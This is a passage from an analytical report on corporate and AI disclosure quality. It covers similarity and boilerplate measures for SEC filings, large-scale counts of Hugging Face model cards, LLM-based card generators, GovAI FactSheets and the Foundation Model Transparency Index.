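Another approach compares a company's text with its own text from the year before. Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, applied it to the part of the report in which managers explain the year's results. Software turns each text into a list of word counts. If a word appears *a* times in last year's text and *b* times in this year's, and Σ means adding up over all the words, then:

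> similarity = Σ*ab* ÷ (√Σ*a*² × √Σ*b*²)

The result is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no word in common. Brown and Tucker subtracted it from 1 and adjusted for length to get a modification score. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) used the same formula alongside simpler ones, such as the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either.

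Here are two invented passages about an AI model's training data. The first is generic:

> We train our models on a diverse collection of data from public and licensed sources. We filter the data to improve quality and reduce risk.

The second is specific, apart from its last sentence:

> We trained the model on Common Crawl web pages collected through March 2026 and 40,000 novels licensed from Harlow Press. We filter the data to improve quality and reduce risk.

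Suppose many developers use the phrases "a diverse collection of" and "filter the data to". Suppose also that next year the first developer changes nothing, and the second changes only the year, from 2026 to 2027.

| Measure | Generic passage | Specific passage |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | 25 of 25 words, 100% | 10 of 30 words, 33% |
| Specificity | 0 items in 25 words, 0% | 3 items in 30 words, 10% |
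| Similarity to next year's text | 1.00 | 35 ÷ 36, or 0.97 |

The first two measures separate the passages well. The third barely does, because a one-word change is tiny even when it means another year of data. The three named items are Common Crawl, March 2026 and Harlow Press. The software doesn't count "40,000 novels" because it recognises percentages and sums of money but not plain quantities.

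All three measures can mislead. The passage would get the same scores even if Harlow Press had never licensed anything to the developer. A developer could also raise its specificity score by adding the company's address. Shared wording can be informative, as with the banks that told Californians in nearly identical sentences that they would not share their data without permission.

Companies may also write alike because they share advisers. Mauritz (2021), in *The Role of Individual Audit Partners*, compared about 3.3 million pairs of companies and found that the wording of management reports was 30% more similar when the same individual auditor had signed off both. Edelman similarly described lawyers and personnel managers spreading compliance procedures among employers. Mauritz's finding supports the third prediction's claim that text will converge, but not the idea that each firm has decided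 to hide something.

### Longer reports, less specific on average

*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) tracked these measures in American annual reports from 1996 to 2013. The reports became longer, more repetitive, less specific and harder to read, with more boilerplate and more text carried over from the year before.

The growth was large, though estimates differ. ThinkAdvisor's *Why You Should Read Those Boring 10-K Filings* (2018) puts the typical report at about 15,000 words in 1995 and more than 60,000 in 2017. NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?* reports a steeper rise, to more than six times the 1995 length by 2014.

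New rules were the main cause. Dyer and colleagues used software to sort the text into 150 topics and found that three accounted for nearly all the growth: the valuation of assets at current prices, controls over financial reporting, and risk factors. Regulators or accounting standard-setters had introduced new requirements on all three.

Although this appears to strongly support the first prediction, that a duty to disclose will replace silence with generic text, a falling average does not prove that readers learned less. If an old report has 900 named items in 15,000 words and a new one has 2,400 in 60,000, specificity drops from 6% to 4%, yet the new report contains 1,500 more named items. They are harder to find, but this matters much less to a computer than to a person. In a published response, *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, Miller (2017) also warned against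 drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in such a broad study.

One mandate had the opposite effect. Lang and Stice-Lawrence examined annual reports from 1998 to 2011 by more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries outside the United States. In those years many countries required companies to adopt the International Financial Reporting Standards, a common set of accounting rules. Reports got longer after the switch, but boilerplate fell. The most likely explanation is that accounting rules require specific figures and explanations that an auditor checks, whereas American risk factors are open-ended warnings. The first prediction was always limited to laws that tolerate vagueness, and this result suggests that the limit matters.

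### Do investors reward specific answers?

Hope and colleagues found that the stock market responded more strongly to the reports of companies whose risk factors were more specific. Financial analysts were also better able to judge how risky those companies were. That suggests at least some readers use the details, though companies with more news may have more details to give.

A stronger response can be unfavourable. Baker, in *Fact and Opinion*, summarises research in which specific language had a more positive effect on share prices than general language, but adding risk factors made prices fall. Baker calls the measures in this research "relatively coarse".

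Experiments suggest when specific disclosure helps a company. In *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments*, people were more willing to invest when a company gave specific details about the causes of a risk, because the risk then seemed more knowable. Details about its consequences did not have the same effect. *Fruitless effort?* (2025) reports two experiments on how companies describe their risk management. Amateur investors judged a company more favourably when it gave a specific description than when it gave none.

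If real investors react the same way, a company gains much more from being precise about its precautions than about the damage it might suffer. That is close to the second prediction. This incentive may matter for newer duties such as the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which requires listed companies to describe how they manage the risk of cyberattacks. A company could fill its description with accurate details about committees and procedures without telling the reader how exposed it is.

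### When boilerplate changes

Investors could have made money by tracking changes in the wording of company reports, which hardly anyone reads. Cohen and colleagues measured how much American companies changed the text of their quarterly and annual reports from 1995 to 2014. They then tested a hypothetical strategy of buying shares in the companies that had changed least and betting against those that had changed most. It would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard models of risk could explain, or over 22% a year.

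Changes to the risk factors were especially informative, as were changes to passages on lawsuits or top executives. Cohen and colleagues found that rewritten reports predicted lower profits and even bankruptcies. Share prices did not react when the reports came out but moved months later, when the bad news emerged elsewhere, so investors had apparently overlooked a public warning. A later study, *Textual Changes in 10-Ks and Stock Price Crash Risk* (2023), used a neural network to measure the changes and found that they also predicted a higher risk of a share price crash over the following year.

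Changes to boilerplate can be informative even when the boilerplate itself is not, because copying last year's text is the easiest thing to do and a company usually departs from it for a reason. For example, a company might write "we may lose a major customer" for ten years and then write "we have lost a major customer". The old sentence was uninformative because it was true of almost any firm, but the lawyers could not safely leave it there once the customer had gone. Four of the six words are the same, which gives a similarity of 0.67 for the sentence. Someone reading a 60,000-word report from start to finish would probably miss the change, but software that compares the two versions can find it in a second.

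Even a change from one generic sentence to another can be informative. If a company replaces "we believe our facilities are adequate" with "our facilities may not be adequate", both sentences give little detail about the facilities, but the change shows that someone decided the first was no longer safe to publish.

The signal depends on the company facing some penalty for leaving an outdated statement in place, and on readers being able to get the earlier version. Shareholders can sue over misleading reports, and the SEC keeps old reports in a public archive. If an AI developer faces no consequences for stale wording, or can quietly edit or replace a web page, an unchanged sentence is much weaker evidence that nothing has happened.

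The result also complicates the third prediction, that wording will stay the same for years even as the facts change. Brown and Tucker found that companies whose finances had changed more rewrote more of the text. Over the decade they studied, however, companies changed less of it each year even as it got longer, and share prices responded less to the changes. The prediction is therefore right about the trend, but too strong if it means that companies ignore events altogether.

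### What made companies rewrite

SEC staff review companies' filings and send comment letters asking them to explain or improve something. The letters later become public. In *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) found that companies that had not received a letter about their risk factors changed their risk factor disclosures more after the SEC had written to their industry's leader or to other competitors. Bills and colleagues later found that such effects also spread through auditors who work for several companies in the same industry.

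This is the best evidence so far for the fourth prediction, that firms write for a capable reader who can punish them. The SEC did not need to fine anyone or write to every company, but its letter can only influence other companies if they see it. Similarly, if the EU's AI Office sends one developer a formal request about a vague answer, other developers will learn very little unless they find out what the office wrote.

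Brown and colleagues measured changes to risk factors, which do not always make them more specific. A company might respond to a letter sent to a competitor by adding another generic warning or by copying the competitor's corrected text.

A regulator can even encourage companies to write alike. Brown, Ma and Tucker (2023), in *Financial Statement Similarity*, found that companies whose financial statements differed more from their competitors' were more likely to get a comment letter, but only after the SEC began using software, which the press nicknamed "RoboCop", to compare companies. The study concerns financial statements rather than descriptions of risk, and an unexplained difference in a financial statement may well be an error. But a regulator that used similar software to look for unusual answers in AI documents could end up questioning the only developer that had written something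 specific.

In 2020 the SEC changed its rules on risk factors. Companies must now put risks that could apply to any business at the end of the risk factors section, under the heading "General Risk Factors", unless they explain how those risks affect them in particular. If the section is longer than 15 pages, they must also summarize it in no more than two pages.

The rule allows boilerplate but makes companies label it, which saves readers time and gives companies that dislike the label a reason to add some facts. Its weakness is that companies decide which warnings are generic. A firm can make a generic warning look particular by mentioning its own name and a product or two, which also raises the specificity score.

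## Model cards counted at scale, and software that writes them

Unlike bank privacy notices and company reports, model cards on Hugging Face are voluntary. Most researchers who have counted what these cards contain checked only whether the developer had written anything on each subject. Their counts show how many subjects developers leave blank and would have to fill in under a legal duty, but not how developers would respond to that duty.

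### Four large counts

Liang and colleagues, who ran the download experiment described earlier, examined all 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022. Fewer than half (32,111) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. They identified sections by keyword, so a mention of CO2 counted as a section on environmental impact. By that measure, 74.3% of the cards had a section on training, 17.4% on limitations, 15.4% on evaluation and 2.0% on environmental impact.

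The share of cards with a training section overstates how many describe the training data. The researchers sorted the sentences in these sections by topic and found training data discussed in only 32.7% of the sections, or about a quarter of all cards. Training settings, such as how many examples the model processed at a time, appeared in 39.5% of the sections.

By 2025 the site was about 25 times as large. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models and found that 67% had a card. The median card was 238 words long and the shortest was 11 characters, but they did not count sections. When one developer adapted another's model, for example by training it further on new data, the adapted model's card was on average about half as long as the original's. About 30% of adapted models had a card with the phrase "automatically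 generated" or "generated automatically". This is a rough measure, since a card written by software may not include either phrase, and a person may have added to a card that does.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, used a finer scale, grading 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 subjects and recording each as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and test scores. About 65% had something on safety tests and about 60% on bias, but these passages were often superficial. The cards covered many types and sizes of model, so the rates probably don't represent the site as a whole.

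The same study found 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. A keyword search is bound to miss some sections when names vary this much, so the true rates in 2022 may have been higher than Liang and colleagues reported.

The most recent and most automated count dates from July 2026. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a program to convert the pages of the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads into "AI bills of materials", machine-readable records of what each model is made from. They then counted the fields the program had filled. Licences appeared in 73% of the records, datasets in 39%, training settings in 25%, technical limitations in 17% and safety risks in 10%. Intended use, ethical considerations and performance metrics appeared in none.

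### Why the zeros are probably wrong

A rate of exactly zero among nearly 98,000 models is suspicious. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) sorted the contents of 48 long cards for popular Hugging Face models under standard headings and corrected the results by hand. All 48 described the model's intended uses. They included the cards for OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper and the language model Bloom, and both models almost certainly had more than 100 downloads.

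In the July 2026 records, the program filled in the "primary purpose" field for 99.99% of the models but left "intended use" empty for all of them, although the two fields cover much the same information. It probably copied the primary purpose from the label that developers attach to a model, such as "text generation", and failed to find the intended use in the prose of the card.

The program comes from OWASP, a software security non-profit. OWASP warns on the tool's page that much of the information about models is unstructured, and its *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) lists better field checks and extraction as work under way. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the program's limitations may affect which fields appear, but they describe the zeros as gaps in documentation. It is safer to ignore the zeros and treat the other low rates as minimums. In *ALOHA*, D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues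 (2025) tried a similar program on 312 models and also had trouble with missing metadata and cards that followed no standard.

The program also made the opposite mistake, counting placeholder text as a description. It recorded a description for 99.99% of the models, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. The placeholder may have come from the program rather than the developers, but either way the field counted towards the record's completeness score.

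### Which fields developers leave empty

The table shows how often each subject appeared, but the samples and methods differ too much to show a trend over time.

| Subject | Liang and colleagues, all cards, 2022 | Their 100 most downloaded | Mamirov and colleagues, 100 cards | Erfan and colleagues, 97,940 records | Toma and colleagues, 48 long cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 74% (anything on training) | 81% (anything on training) | – | 39% | 94% |
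| Test results | 15% | 47% | Over 90% | Unreliable | 71% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% | – | 17% | 94% |
| Safety or ethics | – | – | About 65% (safety tests) | 10% | 73% |
| Licence | – | – | – | 73% | 71% |
| Energy or emissions | 2% | 9% | – | 0.02% | – |

The second prediction is that risky fields in required documents stay generic while harmless ones become specific. Similar incentives should affect voluntary cards, whose writers can also leave out a risky subject.

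Some of the evidence fits the prediction of empty compliance. Developers in the *AI Transparency Atlas* sample described their models' architecture in detail but often dealt with safety superficially. Mamirov and colleagues also had language models grade the public documentation of 50 models, including some from leading developers. Together, the documentation lost 148 of the 200 points available for tests of deceptive behaviour. But the sample included image models, for which such tests may make little sense.

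Liang and colleagues found that 11.6% of limitations sections across all the cards contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was "not intended for production". Among the 100 most downloaded models, the share was 89.2%. Developers with many users were more likely to write about limitations, but when they did, they nearly always also included a disclaimer to protect themselves. A disclaimer can still be useful, as when it warns doctors not to use a model for diagnosis.

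Other evidence suggests that developers leave information out because providing it takes effort, rather than because it is risky. Of the 48 long cards, 30 omitted the hardware needed to load the model, although disclosing it carries almost no risk. Eighteen had no date. Only three had no information about the training datasets, which are a common source of lawsuits. Results for combinations of groups, such as older women, were missing from 44 of the cards, although Mitchell and colleagues had designed the model card partly to report them. Those results take extra work to produce and may be embarrassing, so effort and risk could both explain their absence.

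The environmental sections are the best evidence that developers leave sections out because of the effort involved. Of the 639 that Liang and colleagues found, 542 came from AutoNLP and AutoTrain, programs that train a model and write part of its card. Only 97 of the 32,111 cards, or 0.3%, had an environmental section from any other source. Developers were apparently willing to publish their emissions when software filled in the figure. But most of them probably had small models with small emissions, and a company that had spent months training a very large model might have been less willing.

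### Hobbyists and copies

These low rates may have little to do with evasion. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, and many who do are students or hobbyists with no legal department and no duty to document anything. Many models are also adaptations or compressed copies of someone else's. A person who compresses Meta's Llama to run on a laptop need not describe its training data again if the page links to Meta's card.

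This probably explains part of the shrinkage in cards that Laufer and colleagues found. It doesn't explain the missing cards, because models with no recorded parent or offspring were much more likely to have none. Copies can also raise average completeness scores. In the July 2026 study, 269 models shared the highest score, and many of them were compressed versions of well-known models.

Hobbyists and copies do not fully explain the gaps between fields, which shrink among the leading models but do not disappear. In 2022, cards for the 100 most downloaded models were 42 percentage points more likely to cover training than limitations, compared with 57 points for all cards. Hobbyists and copies seem to account for much of the low overall rate, but less of the difference between fields.

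Some developers also seem to document more than others. Among models whose records linked to a research paper and named a dataset, 49% listed technical limitations, compared with 7% of models with neither. Naming datasets and listing limitations tended to go together, whereas developers who were hiding awkward facts could have named their datasets and left out the limitations. The counts therefore support the second prediction only weakly, and the bank privacy forms remain the better evidence for it.

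The counts provide only a baseline for the first prediction, that a duty to disclose replaces blanks with generic answers. They show that blanks are very common when disclosure is voluntary. Software could fill those blanks without any new law.

### How software writes a model card

Toma and colleagues built a generator called MCGenie, which works in four steps:

1. It collects a model's configuration files, code and research paper, if there is one. It leaves out the model's parameters, and the researchers shortened or removed some very long files.
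2. It adds a template with 11 sections and a description of what belongs in each.
3. It instructs a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to fill in the template from those files alone and to cite a file for every piece of information.
4. If the files do not contain an answer, the language model must write "Insufficient information".

The researchers removed the existing cards for the same 48 popular models, generated new ones and compared the two sets. The average similarity was about 0.9 on a scale where 1 means practically the same content. A jury of language models judged 26 of the 48 generated cards (54%) entirely correct. Most of the others had one faulty section.

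About 60% of the errors were misreported facts, such as the wrong dataset size. Another 23% were claims that the files did not support, as when MCGenie inferred which language a model specialised in from the model's name. Some of the remaining errors came from the source files. For example, Bloom's configuration file and research paper give different vocabulary sizes.

"Entirely correct" is a weaker result than it sounds. Two language models judged each card, and a third settled disagreements. One of the two was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written the cards. The researchers did not check by hand whether the flagged errors were real. The jury also checked only whether the files supported each section, so a sentence such as "the model may reflect biases in its training data" would pass easily for almost any model.

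### Why similarity does not measure information

The similarity score works like the one for company reports, except that the software compares numbers representing each document's meaning instead of its word counts. The score measures how close the generated card is to the original, so a high score indicates a good card only if the original was good. If the original described the training data as "diverse", a generated card that repeated the word would score very well but give the reader no useful information.

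Sections that developers usually leave empty, such as decision thresholds and results for combinations of groups, also had some of the highest similarity scores. The lowest scores were for caveats, recommendations and the reasons for choosing particular data, which take some judgement to write.

Toma and colleagues then regenerated the cards for the 26 models that had a research paper, this time without the paper.

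| Section | Blank with all files, of 48 cards | Blank without the paper, of 26 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training datasets | 17 | 17 |
| Reasons for choosing the training data | 21 | 26 |
| Evaluation datasets | 17 | 23 |
| Ethical considerations | 15 | 18 |
| Recommendations | 11 | 20 |

The two columns cover different sets of models, but four of the five rows have more blanks among 26 cards than among all 48. A reader would have lost most of the information on how the developers tested the model. Yet the median similarity between the cards written with and without the paper was 0.91, about the same as between MCGenie's cards and the originals. A card can therefore score 0.9 for similarity even when it has lost a great deal of information.

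The test also shows that a generator can report only what somebody has already written down. The developers' own cards named training datasets for 45 of the 48 models, while MCGenie's named them for 31. MCGenie did better than the developers at describing how the training data had been prepared, reducing the number of blanks from 20 to 7, presumably because that information was in the files but developers hadn't copied it into their cards.

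### Boilerplate from a program told not to add anything

The same researchers built a second program, MCTidy, that only rearranges an existing card under standard headings. They told the language model behind it to add nothing and to write "Not available" under any heading the card had no content for. The median card kept 93.8% of its information, and only 1.9% of sections contained misplaced text.

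MCTidy nevertheless added or misinterpreted something in 147 of 1,440 sections. It did so most often in the sections on intended users and ethical considerations, in 15 of the 48 cards for each. It supplied stock audiences such as "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators" for models whose developers had named few of these groups or none. In ten cards it copied the template's description of the ethics section into that section. It also added broad claims about safety practices to the card for a chat model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

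Toma and colleagues consider these additions low-risk because they were vague and easy to correct. But vagueness makes them worse for a reader who wants to know what a developer has disclosed. A reader who saw "Not available" would have known that the developer had written nothing about ethics, and the invented text hides that. MCTidy ran on an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, so newer versions may invent less text.

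### From question answering to release records

Card generators have improved quickly. *Unlocking Model Insights* (2023) set 20 questions about each of 25 models, with answers taken from research papers, and found that the language models of the time answered poorly. A year later, *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) introduced CardGen, which retrieves relevant passages from papers and model pages and writes each section from them. CardGen did much better on brevity and ease of understanding than a version that relied on retrieval alone, but neither measure shows whether the text is specific. *MetaGAI* (2026) credits CardGen with making cards more complete but considers the earlier test sets too small, and offers a larger one that human experts helped check.

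NVIDIA now offers a toolkit that reads a model's source code and produces a full card, with separate sections on bias, privacy and safety. This usually takes less than a minute, compared with about 40 minutes for a person in the download experiment. Source code can show how a model works, but it seldom shows which people the model works poorly for or how its developer obtained the data.

Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifying software compliance*, studied the technical file that the EU AI Act will require for high-risk systems. They documented two prototypes based on IBM tutorials, one for approving credit and one for predicting medical costs. The researchers turned a draft of the Act's requirements into a checklist of 65 questions. Their first drafts of the documentation lacked about half of the required information. They used AI tools to find the gaps, wrote text to fill them,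 and ran the tools again to confirm that the gaps were gone.

ChatGPT-3.5 was useless for checking compliance because it rated the first drafts fully compliant. One draft described no risk management system, but ChatGPT-3.5's answer was that the document "adequately addresses this question". DoXpert, a specialised tool that looks up relevant paragraphs before it answers, was correct about 82% of the time. By the end, both documents had more than doubled in length. Three legal experts then reviewed them, and the majority answered "yes" to 94% of the questions about the credit system and 82% of those about the medical one.

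The study was a fair test of the tools, but it also shows how a company could satisfy a checklist by changing only its documentation. When DoXpert found no assessment of human oversight in the credit system's file, the researchers added paragraphs describing several layers of oversight. The system was a prototype, so no loan officers were overseeing it. The experts judged the document's contents and had no working lender to compare them with.

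Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), who work at the software company Red Hat, propose a different kind of automation in *Blueprints of Trust*. The process that builds and releases the software would also produce its system card. Programs would collect the model version and test results from the company's model registry, the origins of the data from its data catalogue, and known hazards from its fault-tracking system. A script would combine these records with a template, check for the required fields, and publish the card with a digital signature. The company could block a release if the card had no security contact or listed a hazard without stating what had been done about it.

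This approach leaves much less room for boilerplate, because a program that copies a test score from a database adds no adjective like "strong". But people would still write the description of what the system is for, and the check on required fields would accept a vague one. The proposal also allows for two versions of each card, so the precise figures could stay in the internal one. The approach so far exists only as a proof of concept.

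### What automation does to the cost of an answer

There is a good case for automating model cards. Software could write cards for the third of Hugging Face models that have none, and update a card whenever the model changes, which developers often neglect to do. It could also replace those 947 section names with one standard set, so that readers could compare models.

The worry is that software can now produce fluent generic text with almost no effort. The invented payoffs from the second section help show when this matters. Suppose software cuts the cost of writing a generic answer from 1 to zero and the cost of a specific answer from 5 to zero, with everything else unchanged. The table compares the risky field in that example with a harmless field with no legal exposure.

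| Situation | Blank | Generic | Specific, risky field | Specific, harmless field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty, written by hand | 0 | −1 | −11 | −1 |
| No duty, written by software | 0 | 0 | −6 | 4 |
| Duty, written by hand | −25 | −2 | −11 | −1 |
| Duty, written by software | −25 | −1 | −6 | 4 |

Without a duty to disclose, a developer using software to write the card has no reason to prefer a blank or a generic answer in the risky field. Any small advantage, such as a more professional-looking page, is then enough to produce boilerplate. In the harmless field, the developer switches from a blank to a specific answer. Automation should therefore widen the gap between the two fields described in the second prediction, even if no law changes. The environmental sections written by AutoTrain and AutoNLP look like an early example of the change in harmless fields.

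Under a duty to disclose, the firm already preferred a generic answer in the risky field, so making that answer cheaper doesn't change its choice. Software may even help the regulator if it makes both kinds of answer free, because the chance of a fine needed to push the firm from a generic answer to a specific one then falls from 20% to 12%. If software makes only the generic answer free, the chance needed rises to 22%.

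Which of these happens depends largely on a firm's records. A company that already stores its test results and data sources the way Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend could produce specific answers with almost no extra work, while a company with poor records could produce only generic ones that easily. Firms that use the same generator may also produce the same sentences, in line with the third prediction. The text of those 542 environmental sections matched the programs' templates exactly.

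The generator MCGenie left many fields blank because its designers instructed it to report when it lacked information. If a law fined firms for blanks but tolerated vague answers, they would have a strong reason to delete that instruction.

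## Expert scoring of AI documents, and interviews with those who write them

Counting filled fields with a program doesn't show whether the answers would help anybody, but people who know the subject can judge that by reading them. Several groups of researchers have graded AI documents this way, and one group also interviewed some of the firms that write such documents and the officials who receive them.

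### A form for selling AI to American cities

The GovAI Coalition is an alliance of American state and local governments, founded in 2023, whose members want better information about the AI they buy. Its FactSheet is a template of 23 open-ended questions about what a product is for, how the seller trained and tested it, and how the seller manages its risks. No law requires firms to complete one, but they now have to submit one before they can join the coalition or sell to its members, so the FactSheet is less voluntary than a model card on Hugging Face. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that the forms are complete, which is close to the situation in the first prediction, where firms are penalized for leaving blanks but not for vague answers.

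*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 FactSheets that firms had submitted by October 2025. Two of the researchers separately scored the answers using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. Scores ran from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information), and the two settled their disagreements by discussion.

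The scores varied greatly between fields. Sixteen of the 39 forms got the top score for describing the product's purpose and limits. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, ten the middle one and seven the top one. Twenty-one forms reported no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned some measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number.

Many answers on training data were boilerplate. One firm wrote that its dataset was "collected with proprietary methods". Another wrote that its models had learned from "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet", which is almost what OpenAI writes about GPT-6 Astra. Even the answers with a middle score usually left out something a city would need. A firm selling software that reviews building permits said it had trained the software on old project files from municipal permit departments, but did not name the municipalities.

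Where firms did report test results, buyers could do little with them. One firm claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test questions. No firm reported a test on a public dataset, so a city could not compare two products. Some firms answered the question about performance with business benefits, reporting that their product cut the time needed to write a report by 70% to 90%.

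These scores fit the second prediction, that firms will be specific in harmless fields and generic in risky ones, but the rubric is harder to satisfy in some fields than in others. A firm can get full marks on intended use by stating clearly what its product does, while a good answer on training data has to explain where the data came from and whom it represents. The forms fit the first prediction less well. Many firms still left the question about their responsible-AI strategy blank, gave a broken link, or wrote that the work was in progress, so a check for completeness evidently didn't catch everything.

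### Why the sellers held back

Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed 19 people, nine from firms and ten from public agencies, for 60 to 90 minutes each. None of the firms had more than 200 employees, and most had 50 or fewer.

Several firms worried about competitors. American public records laws let anyone request government documents, so the firms assumed that rivals would read whatever they wrote. One said that an answer "could get right into your competitor's hands". Another would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". The economists' argument about silence fails when disclosure can harm a firm in this way.

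Other firms could not have given a better answer because they had built their products on models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, whose developers had not told them what was in the training data. Some suggested that the template offer a list of common models to choose from. EU law now entitles such companies to information on the type and origin of a model's training data, but the American firms depended on whatever the developer chose to publish.

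Firms also treated the form as an advertisement. The coalition keeps completed FactSheets in a searchable register, and one small firm hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. The answers contained promotional language, such as a promise to "revolutionize government operations". A firm that expects customers to first learn about its product from the form has little reason to describe the product's failures there.

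More specialised questions might help. In *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) recommended a more sector-based approach to the EU's rules for high-risk systems. A form written for one sector could leave much less room for a sales pitch by replacing an open question about performance with a precise one, such as how often the software wrongly rejects a permit application.

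### What the buyers did with the forms

The officials wanted different things from the FactSheet. A finance specialist in a small city did not care how the AI worked, only whether it solved the problem. An AI programme manager in a larger city was "always thinking about training data", out of concern that the technology puts women and people of colour at greater risk. Other officials wanted to know whether a product would keep learning from the city's own data. Both officials and sellers doubted that agencies always had the expertise to interpret detailed technical answers.

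Agencies that could not judge a product from its form often relied on certificates instead, such as those for ISO standards. These certificates give some assurance about how a company is run, but they don't show whether its model is accurate or biased.

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that a thin form can still be useful if the buyer uses it to start a conversation. For example, when one firm wrote that it managed bias "by a mandatory human review process", an official could have asked who carries out the reviews and what they look for. One privacy specialist recalled that a seller gave an honest but imperfect answer because it trusted the agency not to use the answer against it. The researchers therefore advise governments to keep the form for early discussions and to judge quality through audits, trials and tests.

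This is plausible, but the interviews do not show how often it happens, because the researchers did not track how many vague answers led to better ones. The researchers also recruited from active members of a coalition in which they themselves volunteered, so they probably met firms and officials who were unusually willing to talk. A blank field could prompt the same questions as a vague one. And if a city learns something useful in a phone call, the next city to consider the product still starts with the same uninformative form.

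The results also complicate the fourth prediction, that answers will be specific where a capable reader can reward or punish the firm. A city's refusal to buy is a serious threat to a firm with 20 employees, yet more than half of the firms told the city almost nothing about their training data. Some buyers evidently did not use their power, and others did not want the information. The firms did best on intended use, which interested nearly every buyer but was also the safest subject to write about, so this result could support either the second prediction or the fourth.

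### Thirteen leading developers compared

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded much larger companies on what they had chosen to disclose. This is the index that gave Google no credit for its generic answer about acquiring data. It has 100 indicators: 34 on the resources used to build a model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on how people use it afterwards. To meet one indicator, a company must identify its five largest sources of licensed data.

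The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven wrote their own reports for the index. For the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, the researchers collected public information with help from AI agents, whose findings they checked by hand. They gave little credit for statements about a company's general practices. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* notes that Anthropic's privacy pages described how its web crawler behaves but did not specify the sources of data for Claude 4.

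The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. The 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable, because the researchers replaced many of the indicators and added harder subjects, such as how companies acquire data and monitor their models after release. The group of companies also changed. Every company in the 2024 edition had written its own report, which tends to raise a score, but almost half of those in the 2025 edition had not.

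These changes could explain the smaller declines, such as Amazon's two points, Anthropic's five and Google's six. Meta's loss of 29 points and Mistral's of 37 are harder to explain this way, although Mistral was one of the companies that did not submit a report. The clearest sign of a real retreat is that the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model in 2024 but not in 2025. This comparison covers the same three facts in both years, so it does not depend on the index's design.

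Companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models. They said much more about test results, but no company adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. This overlap can inflate the scores, as in the smile-detector example.

### Do business customers get better answers?

The three companies at the top of the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. They averaged 78 points, with IBM scoring 95, while the other ten averaged about 30. This is roughly the gap one would expect if business customers are the capable readers in the fourth prediction.

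Three companies is a small sample, though, and Amazon does not fit the pattern. Wan and colleagues also class it as business-focused, but it finished in a middle group that averaged 36. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked close together in the middle. The researchers suspect that such companies want to avoid a humiliating score but see little benefit in a very high one. The leaders may also have worked harder on their submissions, since companies that wrote their own reports and discussed them with the researchers scored considerably higher.

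The EU's training-data summaries raise another doubt. By early December 2026, AI Accountability Lab had listed 46 models that, in its preliminary view, legally needed a summary but for which it could not find one. Four were IBM's and two were Writer's, and neither company appears among the 80 summaries it did find. The lab may have overlooked some documents. But if its list is right, IBM, the company with the best voluntary disclosure in the world, had not posted a document that the law requires.

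One possible explanation is that the two documents have different readers. IBM's voluntary disclosures help it win business customers, who like to know what they are buying. The EU summary is largely for copyright holders, who are not customers and may sue. That would give IBM more reason to take care over the voluntary disclosures.

### California's twelve topics

OpenAI covers the twelve topics of California's AB 2013 in five short paragraphs. Anthropic's document is longer and follows the law's list point by point. Two readers have gone through it in detail: the law firm Goodwin, in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), and Tyler Johnston, a critic of both companies' disclosures, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*. Neither mentions a summary from Google. The table shows how OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with eleven of the topics.

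| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, partners, users, trainers and researchers | Public web pages, other companies, users, labelling services |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio, audiovisual | Text, images, human preferences, safety data |
| Copyright and public domain | Some "may be protected", some in the public domain | Some may be protected, some in the public domain |
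| Bought or licensed | Gets access through partners | Obtains some through commercial arrangements |
| Personal information | May be included | Present "incidentally" |
| Aggregate consumer information | May be included | May be included if the sources contain it |
| Cleaning and processing | "A variety of techniques" | Tools to obscure sensitive data, when appropriate |
| Collection period | About 2018 to the present | Varies by model, with a reference to the system cards |
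| First use | 2021 | No date |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Yes |

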